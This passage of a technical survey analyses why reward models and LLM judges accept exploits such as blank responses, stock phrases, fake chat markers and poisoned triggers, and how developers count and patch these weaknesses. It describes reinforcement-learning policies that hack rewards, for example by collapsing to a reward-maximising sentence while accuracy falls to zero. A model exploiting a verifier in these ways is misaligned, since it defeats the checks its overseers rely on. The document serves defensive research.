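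Bugs can also come from wrong labels. Nakkiran built a task with no non-robust features, in which a network had to tell all-black images from all-white ones. He added slight noise to the pixels and made 10% of the labels wrong, then trained a network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing the pixels by 0.01, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), reversed the network's classification of almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Training data for verifiers also contain wrong labels, so some bugs in verifiers could have this origin. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large set of step-by-step grades for mathematical solutions.

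Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned the transfer test into a score. They train several copies of the attacked model from different random seeds and average their outputs. Let f̃(x) be this average, a list of class probabilities for image x. For an original image x_src and its altered version x_adv, the score is

JS_Δ = JS(f̃(x_src), f̃(x_adv)) / ρ.

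JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for two ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the alteration's target class. Without the divisor, an ensemble with more confident outputs would produce larger scores.

Suppose there are two classes, and the ensemble typically gives a dog picture a 95% probability of being a dog and a cat picture 5%. If an alteration lowers the probability for a dog picture to 90%, the score is about 0.1. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the score is 1, because the ensemble now gives the picture the same probability as a typical cat picture. An alteration that fools the attacked model but scores near 0 exploits something the other copies lack. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, though they expect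 bugs and features to lie on a continuum.

A second experiment supports this reading of the score. The attacked model had been trained on randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images, which should push it towards features that survive such changes. Crawford and colleagues applied the same random changes to adversarial examples. The model still gave ordinary ones their target label 95.1% of the time. It gave examples built not to transfer, by Nakkiran's method, their target label only 3.9% of the time and their true label 85.7% of the time. The non-transferring examples therefore depended on precise details of the adversarial image, unlike most real features.

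The mix of bugs and features changes with the size of the alteration. The table covers successful adversarial examples for a standard CIFAR-10 network. Sizes are in steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

| Largest change to any pixel | Share scoring below 0.01 | Share scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3 steps | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5 steps | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8 steps | 0.0% | 0.2% |

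Small alterations often exploit bugs, and larger ones nearly always change features. A repair can remove most of the bugs and leave the features as easy to manipulate as before. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network toward weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, cut the share scoring below 0.01 at one step from 23.1% to 0.5%. But the smallest change that altered the features stayed at 0.38 on average, compared with 1.61 for a network trained on adversarial examples.

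### Verifiers with a common ancestor

Transfer between verifiers is much harder to interpret. The image classifiers in these experiments started from random weights, so they had little in common except their architecture, training method and data. Retraining a fine-tuned judge with a new random seed changes the order of the graded examples and the starting values of any added weights, but every copy starts from the same pretrained language model and inherits any blind spots it has. An exploit of an inherited blind spot would work on all the copies, and an investigator could easily mistake it for an exploit of a feature in the graded data.

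A better design would be to fine-tune several base models on the same graded data, and one base model on several sets of graded data. If the exploit works on every verifier fine-tuned on a particular set, whatever its base model, the cue is probably in that set. If it works on every verifier with a particular base model, the cause lies in pretraining and could be either a predictive pattern in the pretraining text or a bug in the weights. Even this design can't fully separate the causes, because base models from different developers are trained on overlapping text.

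Some evidence suggests that a judge's base model affects how easily it is fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which appending realistic tokens to a response led to false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama models, but at most 23% for judges based on Qwen and Gemma models. This difference is consistent with a cause in pretraining, although the model families may also differ in their later training.

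A failure to transfer is ambiguous too. RoBERTa resisted three patterns that BERT used, so an exploit of a real feature may fail on a model that learned from the same data but came to rely on other cues. Testing several retrained copies of the same verifier would be safer before calling an exploit a bug.

Transfer between questions is also different from transfer between models. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) optimised token strings separately for each of three process reward models. On the smallest, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the longest string raised the mean score of flawed solutions to eight new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The best gain on new problems was 0.07 for the 7B model in the same family and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A string that works on new questions exploits a weakness that does not depend on the question, but that weakness could still be a bug in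 one model.

### Training on relabelled exploits

Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial examples, each labelled with the attack's target class, and it did well on ordinary images. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with his own adversarial examples, and the new network scored 2.5% on ordinary images, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned the visible content of the training images. When he shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels, its accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 40.4% for a network trained on standard adversarial examples.

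Crawford and colleagues found the same pattern. With ordinary adversarial examples, accuracy on the original task was 62.0% for random target labels and 33.4% for deterministic ones. With non-transferring examples, it fell to 11.3% and 7.8%. The transfer test and the relabelling test therefore tend to agree on images, which is useful because they have different confounds.

One confound is that the labels themselves can carry information. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, unaltered. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace argued that a model's mistakes reveal what it has learned, so a new model can partly copy it from mistakes alone. Ilyas and colleagues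 replied that the new model must be picking up useful features, or it would not do well on ordinary images. They added that a new network does not learn such features from Nakkiran's examples, even though their labels also match the original model's predictions.

Wallace's result shows that success on the test can come from the original model's mistakes in general, even if the alterations contribute nothing. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured a second confound, the traces of robust features that random targets can leave. A linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images after training on the random-target set, but only 6.81% after training on the deterministic-target set.

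For a verifier, the closest equivalent of the deterministic version would be to train a new verifier on two groups of responses. The first group would contain exploits, labelled correct. The second would contain correct responses that the original verifier rejects after a harmless edit, labelled wrong. Every label would be false, so real signs of correctness would be associated with the label "wrong". If the new verifier still graded ordinary responses better than chance, it would probably have learned brittle cues that also occur in ordinary data.

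Pretraining also complicates this test, because a language model already contains a good deal of information about which answers are correct, and light fine-tuning on false labels may not override it. The new verifier could then beat chance without learning anything from the exploits. Training the same base model on the same responses with shuffled labels would give a baseline.

A negative result can also mislead if the exploits are too similar. If every exploit is a blank response, the new verifier can learn only that blank responses are correct. It will then do badly on ordinary responses whether the blank response works through a shared feature or a bug.

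### Features that are useful for only one kind of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful outside the task that produced them. They built one version of an image set that kept only the non-robust features of a standard classifier and another that kept only the robust features of an adversarially trained classifier. They trained networks on each version in four ways: predicting labels, matching different views of an image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. The last three use only the images, without labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training achieves on the original images.

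On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between kinds of training, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

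This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a feature predict the label in the data. A cue can predict "cat" even if it is useless for filling in missing patches. But the result limits how far the same weakness should spread. Reward models, fine-tuned judges and prompted judges are trained differently, so an exploit could use a real feature of a reward model's comparison data and fail on both kinds of judge. The transfer test is therefore most informative between verifiers trained in the same way. An exploit that works on all three kinds needs a further explanation, such as a cue that is useful in all of them or a common base model.

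### Empty responses

Empty responses are the most obvious difficulty for the common-root hypothesis. Correct work is hardly ever blank, so if a developer ran the correlation test on blankness, the odds ratio would probably be well below 1. A verifier that had learned this correlation should reject blank responses. Yet some judges accept them, and policies sometimes find this exploit without help during reinforcement learning.

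The hypothesis can still be true if the verifier responds to the shared feature suggested earlier, the absence of a conflict with the reference answer. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 graded responses are correct and that none of these conflicts with the reference. Of the 500 wrong responses, 480 state a conflicting final answer and 20 break off before stating one. Every response that resembles a blank is wrong, but 500 of the 520 responses without a conflict (96%) are correct. A verifier that accepted every response without a conflict would grade 980 of the 1,000 correctly, and its 20 mistakes might be too few for training to correct.

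The editing test can check this explanation. If the explanation is right, the verifier should reject a blank solution it had accepted once a conflicting final answer is added, and it should accept more ordinary wrong solutions once their final answers are deleted. If deleting the answers has no effect, the verifier probably accepts the blank solution for another reason.

Existing results are mixed. General-Verifier, the fine-tuned judge described earlier, accepted a blank space on most problems but seldom accepted a punctuation mark. Neither input conflicts with the reference answer, so the absence of a conflict can't fully explain this judge's behavior. The result also counts against the simpler idea that the judge accepts any unfamiliar input by default. It may accept blanks because of a bug or a narrower cue that nobody has identified.

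One of the process reward models fits the explanation better. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the policy collapsed to a single stock opening sentence. The reward rose to 1.0 within the first 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The reward model had learned to locate the first wrong step in a solution, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step. The stock sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step. Arguably, the reward model graded the sentence correctly, and the fault lay in treating a response without a wrong step as a good solution. In that case, the absence of errors is the brittle feature, and the rule that turns step scores into a reward is part of the weakness.

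### Judges that supply the answer themselves

Some judges may accept an empty response because they solve the problem themselves, as Zhao and colleagues suspected. Others may treat an opening phrase as the start of a solution, fill in the rest and grade that. Neither exploit depends on a cue that was correlated with correctness in the grading data. Both behaviors would still transfer widely, because any sufficiently capable language model could have them. An investigator who relied on the transfer test alone would therefore wrongly infer a shared feature.

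Replacing the reference answer with a wrong one would help to separate these possibilities. A judge that compares its own solution with the reference should now reject the empty response, at least on problems it can solve. A judge that reacts to a cue in the response should accept it as often as before, unless the cue involves the reference. A judge that imagines the rest of a response might do either, depending on whether it works out an answer or copies the reference. For that case, it would help to have the judge write out its reasoning and to check whether it attributes to the response a final answer that isn't there. (A written explanation may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict, so this is weaker evidence than a change of verdict.)

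Removing the question is a similar intervention. As noted earlier, it eliminated one judge's false positives on grade-school problems, which is consistent with the judge solving the problems itself. A small effect is harder to interpret. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the question for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, its scores for ordinary solutions fell by only 0.07 on average, but changing the numbers in the question but not the solution lowered them by 0.85. The scores therefore depended heavily on the question when it was present.

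### Process reward models and wording

The best evidence that exploits can depend on a brittle property of the response comes from an editing test on another process reward model. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on competition problems using Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the reward model. They then had a language model rephrase the policy's responses to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's mean reward on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain.

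Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the mean score by only 0.01 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 0.02 for the 7B Skywork model. One explanation is that few ordinary solutions contain the rewarded wording, while the trained policy produces it all the time. If so, a developer who tests a verifier by paraphrasing ordinary responses could miss the weakness. But Tiwari and colleagues tested the trained policy's responses on a smaller Skywork model, which may simply be more sensitive to wording. Their comparison also lacks rephrased responses from the untrained policy, which would show how much any rephrasing lowers the smaller model's reward.

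The result also doesn't show whether the favoured wording correlated with correctness in the reward model's training data, though it could easily have, since good solutions tend to be fluent. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that these models detect fluency more than they check reasoning, but the rephrasing result alone is equally consistent with a quirk of one model. To distinguish these explanations, a developer would have to count how often the wording appears in the training data or repeat the experiment with a retrained reward model.

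The policy's accuracy on its training problems never rose above about 4%, so most of the reward that survived rephrasing also went to wrong solutions. The surviving 57% of the gain therefore doesn't measure better reasoning. Rephrasing changes the words but keeps the order of the steps, the amount of detail and the appearance of a complete argument, and the reward model may have given higher scores for any of these.

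## Counting the weaknesses behind a set of exploits

One weakness can produce many classes of exploit, and exploits that look alike can work for different reasons. To count the weaknesses behind a list of exploits, a developer therefore has to group the exploits by something other than how they look. There are four common ways to do this, and they can give different counts.

| Basis for grouping | Two exploits belong together if | How it can mislead |
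|---|---|---|
| Surface markers | They contain the same kind of text | One weakness may let many kinds of text through |
| Problems flipped | They fool the verifier on the same problems | Some problems are easy to flip by any means |
| Shift in the hidden state | They change the verifier's internal activations in the same direction | All successful exploits share part of the shift by definition |
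| Sparse-autoencoder features | They activate the same entries in a learned dictionary | An entry can respond to an edit without affecting the verdict |

### Surface markers

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) used an automated search to collect exploits of LLM judges and sorted them into nine classes using rules based on particular markers. Some exploits imitate the markers that separate speakers in a chat, some imitate the heading above a reference answer, and others are short pieces of ordinary text. Two language models given only the class names and one-line definitions sorted the exploits almost exactly as the rules did. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was at least 0.93.

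This agreement means the classes are easy to recognise, but a judge may still accept exploits from several classes for the same reason. Li and colleagues dropped every exploit that contained a special symbol, a speaker marker, an answer heading or a verdict word, and measured how often at least one of the remaining exploits worked. For Omni-Judge, the rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, so nearly all of its failures depended on the markers. For Qwen3-30B, it fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because exploits made of ordinary text also worked on that judge. The marker classes may be a reasonable guide to Omni-Judge's weaknesses, but for Qwen3-30B they could all be forms of a broader weakness that needs no marker.

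### The problems an exploit flips

An exploit flips a problem if it changes the verifier's verdict on that problem from "no" to "yes". The investigator can record each exploit as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every problem it flips, and group exploits with similar rows.

The two responses that worked best on General-Verifier, a blank space (66.8% of the MATH problems) and one opening phrase (55.2%), show what to look for. If the two successes were independent, both responses would work on 0.668 × 0.552 = 37% of the problems. If the phrase worked only where the blank did, the overlap would be 55%, and the smallest possible overlap is 22%. An overlap near 55% would suggest a common weakness, and one near 22% would suggest two. (The weakness itself may depend on the prompt or on how one reads the verdict, since Li and colleagues report that the same ten responses never fooled a judge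 of this name on MATH.)

A large overlap can also arise without a common cause. Suppose a verifier rejects each problem's wrong answer by some margin, one exploit lowers every margin by 3, and an unrelated exploit lowers every margin by 2. The stronger exploit then flips every verdict that the weaker one flips. A pattern in which each exploit flips many verdicts that the other doesn't is more informative, because two exploits that each lower all margins by a fixed amount can't produce it. The effect of at least one of them must depend on the content of the problem.

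The top-ranked exploit of Llama-3.3-70B on MATH flipped 32.7% of the problems, while 61.5% were flipped by at least one of the top ten and 71.0% by at least one of the top 70. Ten independent exploits as strong as the first would have flipped 98%, so the leading exploits seem to work on many of the same problems, although the other nine being weaker could explain some of the shortfall. The full set of 936 flipped 99.85%, including nearly all of the problems that the top 70 missed. This could mean that the judge has further weaknesses, but some of the more than 800 extra attempts at each problem would probably succeed through small quirks of that problem.

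Groups based on flipped problems also gave far worse results than the nine surface classes when Li and colleagues used each to balance the training examples for a more robust judge.

### The shift in the hidden state

An LLM judge computes its verdict from its last hidden state, h. The gap between its scores for "no" and "yes" is

F = (w_No − w_Yes) · h + b,

where w_No and w_Yes are the weight vectors for the two words and b is a constant. The judge answers "no" when F is positive and "yes" when it is negative. The vector w_No − w_Yes gives the readout direction. An exploit's shift is the hidden state with the exploit minus the hidden state without it.

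Principal component analysis divides the variation among many shifts between perpendicular directions, starting with the direction that accounts for the most. If direction i has a share pᵢ of the total variance, the effective number of directions is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

Ten equal shares give 10. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1/0.66, or about 1.5, because the two small directions add little.

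The effective number depends on which exploits the investigator has collected. The formula also works for classes, using each class's share of the exploits. One set that Li and colleagues used had 265 exploits in nine classes: 130 in the largest, 100 in the next, 17 and 8 in two others, and 10 spread over the remaining five. The effective number of classes is about 2.6, but it would be 9 if the search had found the same number of exploits in each class, even with the same judge. An investigator should therefore balance the set before counting, or at least check how much the count changes when one class is left out.

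Li and colleagues examined the shifts from 100 successful flips on each of three judges. The first component accounted for 40% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, 44% in Gemma-3-4B and 60% in Llama-3.2-3B, although the hidden states have between 2,560 and 3,584 dimensions. These shares alone imply between about 2 and 6 effective directions. For the ten responses that Zhao and colleagues chose by hand, the first component accounted for only 25% to 35%.

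The average shift also pointed away from "no". Its cosine with the readout direction was −0.18 for Qwen, −0.15 for Gemma and −0.08 for Llama, whereas a random direction would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. But even for Qwen, the readout direction accounts for only about 3% of the squared length of the average shift. Li and colleagues describe the result as an observation about successful exploits, not a causal mechanism, and warn that choosing only successful exploits biases the alignment.

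### Why a shared direction is weak evidence

That bias follows from the formula for F. An exploit succeeds only if F changes from positive to negative, so its shift must have a component that points away from "no" along the readout direction. The average shift of any set of successful exploits therefore points that way too, even if the exploits have nothing else in common. The comparison with random directions doesn't account for this, because it includes shifts that would not have changed the verdict.

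A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ten exploits have ten unrelated causes. Each moves the hidden state 2 units towards "yes" along the readout direction and 1 unit along a direction of its own, which is perpendicular to the readout direction and to the other nine. Each shift has a squared length of 2² + 1² = 5, and the dot product of any two shifts is 2 × 2 = 4, so every pair has a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8. In a principal component analysis that doesn't subtract the average shift, the first component accounts for 41/50 = 82% of the variance and each of the other nine for 2%.

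| Treatment of the ten shifts | Largest share | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 1.5 |
| Subtract the average shift | 11% | 9 |
| Project out the readout direction | 10% | 10 |

The investigator projects out the readout direction by subtracting each shift's component along it. This leaves only the ten separate movements, so the count is correct.

Li and colleagues subtracted the average, which removes movement that all the exploits share equally. But real exploits differ in how far they move the hidden state towards "yes". If the distance in the example varied around 2 units with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the cause, the readout direction would still account for 53% of the variance after subtracting the average. The effective number would be 3.3, so ten unrelated causes could produce a first component as large as those in the three judges. The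 published cosines are for the average shift, not the first component, so they don't show how much of this concentration comes from the readout direction.

The small cosines suggest that the exploits share some other movement. It could come from a shared weakness or from putting any short, odd text where a solution should be. To tell which, an investigator could measure the shifts from similar texts that the judge rejects. If those shifts are just as concentrated, the concentration doesn't explain why the exploits work.

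Projecting out the readout direction can also make one weakness look like several. Suppose all ten exploits work through a single cue, which moves the hidden state 1 unit along a shared direction. Each text also moves it 2 units along a direction of its own because the words differ. With the readout direction removed, the shared direction accounts for only 28% of the variance, and the effective number is about 7. Comparing each exploit with a rejected text of nearly the same form would cancel much of the movement caused by the wording.

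### Failure profiles

A different approach is to compare how often one verifier fails on different kinds of bad answer. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built RewardHackBench for this purpose. It contains 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a bad one, with 13 patterns of bad answer in five categories:

- fake or unsupported authority
- broken reasoning
- sycophancy, which includes leaving out caveats that the answer needs
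- answers to a related but different question
- good style that hides a flaw

Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers for 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. The bad answers are on average 1% longer than the good ones, so a preference for length can't explain much. The other 419 pairs come from an existing test set.

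Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models on 967 of the pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the good answer higher.

| Reward model | Average | Best pattern | Worst pattern | Category of worst pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 67.5% | 94.3% | 33.9% | Fake authority |
| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 70.0% | 95.5% | 45.7% | Different question |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 74.2% | 100% | 21.4% | Sycophancy |
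| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 82.8% | 100% | 65.7% | Fake authority |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 71.0% | 100% | 43.5% | Style |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 84.1% | 100% | 60.9% | Fake authority |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 71.8% | 100% | 40.0% | Sycophancy |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 79.9% | 100% | 61.4% | Broken reasoning |

GRM-Llama-3.2 has the most uneven results. It scored the good answer higher in every pair for one of the broken-reasoning patterns, but in only 21.4% of pairs where the bad answer left out necessary caveats. Each pattern has 70 test pairs, so chance can't explain the difference. A model with one general fault, such as scoring answers without regard to their content, should do badly on both patterns.

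However, a narrower version of the common-root hypothesis is still possible. A pattern that never misleads GRM-Llama-3.2 isn't an exploit of that model, so the hypothesis doesn't have to explain it. The patterns that do mislead the model could still share a feature that the others lack. A rate of 21.4% suggests that the model has learned to favour something about answers without caveats, perhaps their confident tone. A rate near 50% is more ambiguous, because a model that can't detect a flaw would score about 50% even without a misleading feature.

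An investigator can test the narrower version by comparing patterns across models. If two patterns exploit the same feature, models vulnerable to one should also tend to be vulnerable to the other. In the published rates, the two patterns that answer a different question correlate at 0.91 across the eight models. Two of the three fake-authority patterns correlate at 0.88, but the third correlates at less than 0.1 with either, so patterns that share a label may exploit different weaknesses. These correlations are only suggestive, because the 13 patterns form 78 pairs and, with just eight models, some pairs would correlate strongly by chance. Several of the models also come from the same developer, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

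To edit the reward models, Liu and colleagues also calculated a hidden-state direction for each pattern. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of the bad and good answers over the pairs in which the model scored the bad answer higher. The score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's components, so each difference must have a component along the readout direction. The directions for different patterns therefore share this component, for the same reason the judge exploits do.

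Liu and colleagues conclude that reward hacking involves several directions rather than isolated surface cues. The number of directions their editing method removes is not evidence for this, because they chose three or four patterns per model and kept every direction that wasn't almost an exact combination of the others. The method would keep three or four directions even if the patterns overlapped heavily.

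### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a combination of entries from a large learned dictionary. It computes a zero or positive activation for each entry, then reconstructs the hidden state from those activations. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the activations, so only a few entries should be active at once. Researchers hope that each entry, which they call a feature, will correspond to a single recognisable property. If two exploits that look different activate the same features, they may have a common cause.

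*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses such dictionaries, with 16,384 features each, to study how the edits described earlier (paraphrases, appended phrases and triggers planted by poisoning) reverse a reward model's preference. A feature is unstable under an edit if the edit changes the average absolute difference between the feature's activations on the two responses by more than a chosen threshold. Each kind of edit has its own set of unstable features, and these sets may overlap fully, partly or not at all.

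To see whether these features reveal an edit, the study trained a small classifier on them to tell unedited pairs from pairs whose ranking an edit had reversed. A similar classifier used the raw hidden states instead. The table gives both classifiers' accuracy on comparisons from a set of dialogues about harmless behaviour. The first two rows give the range over four reward models, and the last two cover only the poisoned model.

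| Edit | Raw hidden states | Sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 50.9–56.1% | 92.1–94.9% |
| Appended phrases | 68.9–78.8% | 93.9–98.2% |
| Planted trigger | 54.3% | 92.7% |
| All three, mixed | 66.8% | 93.6% |

The features carry information about the edits that a small classifier can't easily extract from the averaged hidden states. But a classifier can recognise an edit without identifying why the ranking reversed. For example, a reward model might have a feature that responds to an appended warning even if the warning doesn't affect its score. Edited pairs whose ranking did not change would be a useful control, and there were many of them. On the same dialogues, paraphrasing reversed only 31% to 53% of the rankings that the models had originally got right.

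The study does not establish whether the same features are behind all three kinds of edit. Its main results come from a separate classifier for each kind. The mixed classifier was trained on all three, so it could have learned three unrelated sets of features and flagged an edit whenever any of them was active. Its 93.6% accuracy is therefore consistent with either one shared weakness or three separate ones.

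Indirect evidence suggests that the exploits rely on at least some separate features. The trigger reverses preferences because an attacker planted it in one model's training data, but paraphrases and appended phrases also fooled the three models that weren't poisoned. The same internal features could still carry the effect of all three edits in the poisoned model. However, for triggers and appended phrases, suppressing the features chosen for each kind of edit worked much better than suppressing random ones. It worked hardly any better for paraphrases, whose effect seems more diffuse.

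Even within one kind of edit, the classifiers only partly generalised. On one reward model, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% when the appended phrases used new wording, and from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases. Some of what the classifiers learned was therefore specific to the source of the edits and would be unlikely to help with other kinds.

A direct test would be to train the classifier on one kind of edit and test it on another. One could also list the 200 features that shift most under each kind of edit and count how many appear on two lists. Two random lists of 200 from 16,384 features would share only two or three. The real baseline is higher because some features are rarely active, so the random lists should include only features that are active on similar text. A large overlap would be good evidence of a shared internal route, but the investigator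 would still have to remove the shared features to find out whether the reversals depend on them. The number of shared features also wouldn't equal the number of weaknesses, since a larger dictionary may split one property across several features.

### Errors that judges share

The discussion so far has been about how many weaknesses one verifier has, but different verifiers can also make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. The judges were language models from seven model families, and they labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI that had each also been labelled by 100 people. A judge's label counted as an error if it differed from the label that most people chose.

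The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the variance formula that Afrin and Shihab give for averaging judges, the nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The number of independent votes was 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of response comparisons, and 1.94 on MNLI when the judges reasoned step by step before answering.

This number measures how much a panel gains from voting, so it isn't a count of weaknesses. The formula based on variance shares gives about 3.9 for the same judges because it measures how variation is spread across directions rather than how well errors cancel in an average.

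The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the MNLI pairs, slightly above the best single judge's 71.8% but far below the roughly 94% that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on another. Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement because another study did get an improvement by allowing for the correlations.

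Hard questions explain only part of the correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Using judges from different developers made little difference, since the average correlation was 0.389 between model families and about 0.44 within them.

Correlated errors don't show how many causes they have, or whether those causes are predictive features. When all nine judges were wrong, for example, about half of the confusions came from answering "contradiction" too often, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of the pairs. A feature of the sentences may have misled the judges, or they may just have had a stricter idea of what counts as a contradiction.

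The correlations also come from ordinary test items, which exploits often don't resemble. Judges with nearly independent errors on MNLI could all accept a blank response, and judges with highly correlated errors could have different exploits. Studying exploits would require repeating the calculation with exploits as the items and then comparing the classes, as with the reward models above, preferably among judges that are about equally easy to fool overall.

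## Patching a verifier by training on known exploits

A developer can patch a verifier without knowing why its exploits work. The usual method is to label known exploits as wrong, add them to ordinary training data and retrain the verifier. How many exploit classes the examples must cover depends on whether those classes rely on the same weakness in the verifier.

### The procedure

1. Collect exploits and sort them into classes.
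2. Set aside some whole classes for testing.
3. Label the remaining exploits wrong and mix them with ordinary correct and wrong responses.
4. Retrain the verifier. With the same settings, train a control on the ordinary responses alone.
5. Compare the two on the trained classes, the classes set aside and ordinary responses.

Holding out whole classes of exploits keeps near-copies of the training exploits out of the test set, which a random split would not do. The comparison also needs a control verifier retrained on data without exploits, because retraining alone can change the false-positive rate.

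The training mixture has to rule out simple shortcuts that would fit the labels. If every wrong example were an exploit, the verifier could learn to accept anything that looks normal. If correct responses were too rare, it could learn to reject nearly everything. Li and colleagues used 10,000 examples for each judge they patched. Half were correct answers, usually preceded by a short casual phrase. The other half were wrong, split roughly equally among exploits on their own, answers to other problems, and exploits placed in a sentence that looks like part of a solution. They trained only a small set of added weights and kept the original weights fixed. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, this took 24 minutes on one H100 processor, so a developer can repeat a patch many times.

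Labels can be harder to get than computing time. A blank response is wrong whatever the question, but a fluent wrong solution is harder to label because the verifier has already accepted it as correct. Patching methods differ mainly in where these labels come from.

### Provers that supply the examples

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trace the idea to Dario Amodei and colleagues, who proposed in 2016 to search for cases where a reward model and human annotators disagree. The 2016 proposal included no experiment, and paying annotators to find such cases would have been expensive.

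*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, the 2024 paper described earlier, uses problems with known answers. Checking against these answers shows which of the sneaky prover's convincing solutions are wrong, and the verifier trains on those together with correct ones. The provers then train against the new verifier, so a trick that it now rejects no longer earns reward.

In the earlier invented example, a prover that had found the cue would add it to most of its wrong solutions. The cue would become more common in wrong training answers until the verifier's verdict no longer depended on it. The loop could stop the verifier from relying on a feature without anyone identifying that feature, as long as the prover produced the cue in enough different forms.

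Bukharin and colleagues point out that the 2024 method works only for tasks where a rule can check the answer, such as grade-school mathematics. The 2026 version with a separate translator also needs known answers. For open-ended requests, the labels have to come from another source.

### Disagreement between reward models

Bukharin and colleagues used a second reward model in place of an answer key. If the model being patched gives a response a high score and the second model gives it a very low one, the response is probably bad.

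They checked this in a simulated setting where a larger reward model defined true quality. Among ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). Among responses from an automated search for exploits, where the disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. They therefore treated a response as adversarial only if the model under repair scored it above the average ordinary response to the same prompt and the disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

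These labels are fairly reliable. For three large public reward models, human annotators confirmed that the adversarial response was worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs they checked. Each model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Exploits of one model transferred weakly to the others, and did not transfer at all between the two models from the same developer.

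To patch a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one, marked the ordinary one as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the process. After two rounds, their search for adversarial responses no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the patched model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an unpatched one, although in the simulated setting their best quality was only slightly higher. The process took three times as much compute as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, which they attribute to a lack of variety in the adversarial responses.

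However, disagreement can't reveal errors that the models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. In the simulated setting, the two reward models learned from the same data in different orders, so a brittle feature that predicted preference in that data would probably mislead both, while a bug in only one model would make them disagree. The patch set therefore probably contains more bugs than shared features, so the longer training runs are evidence that fixing bugs is useful, but little evidence for or against the common-root hypothesis.

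Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, label each response according to which language model generated it. Responses from a model trained on human preferences are labeled good, and those from a model trained on reversed preferences are labeled bad. The patch set consists of good responses that the reward model scores too low and bad ones that it scores too high, so it addresses both false negatives and false positives. They generate candidates for only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently.

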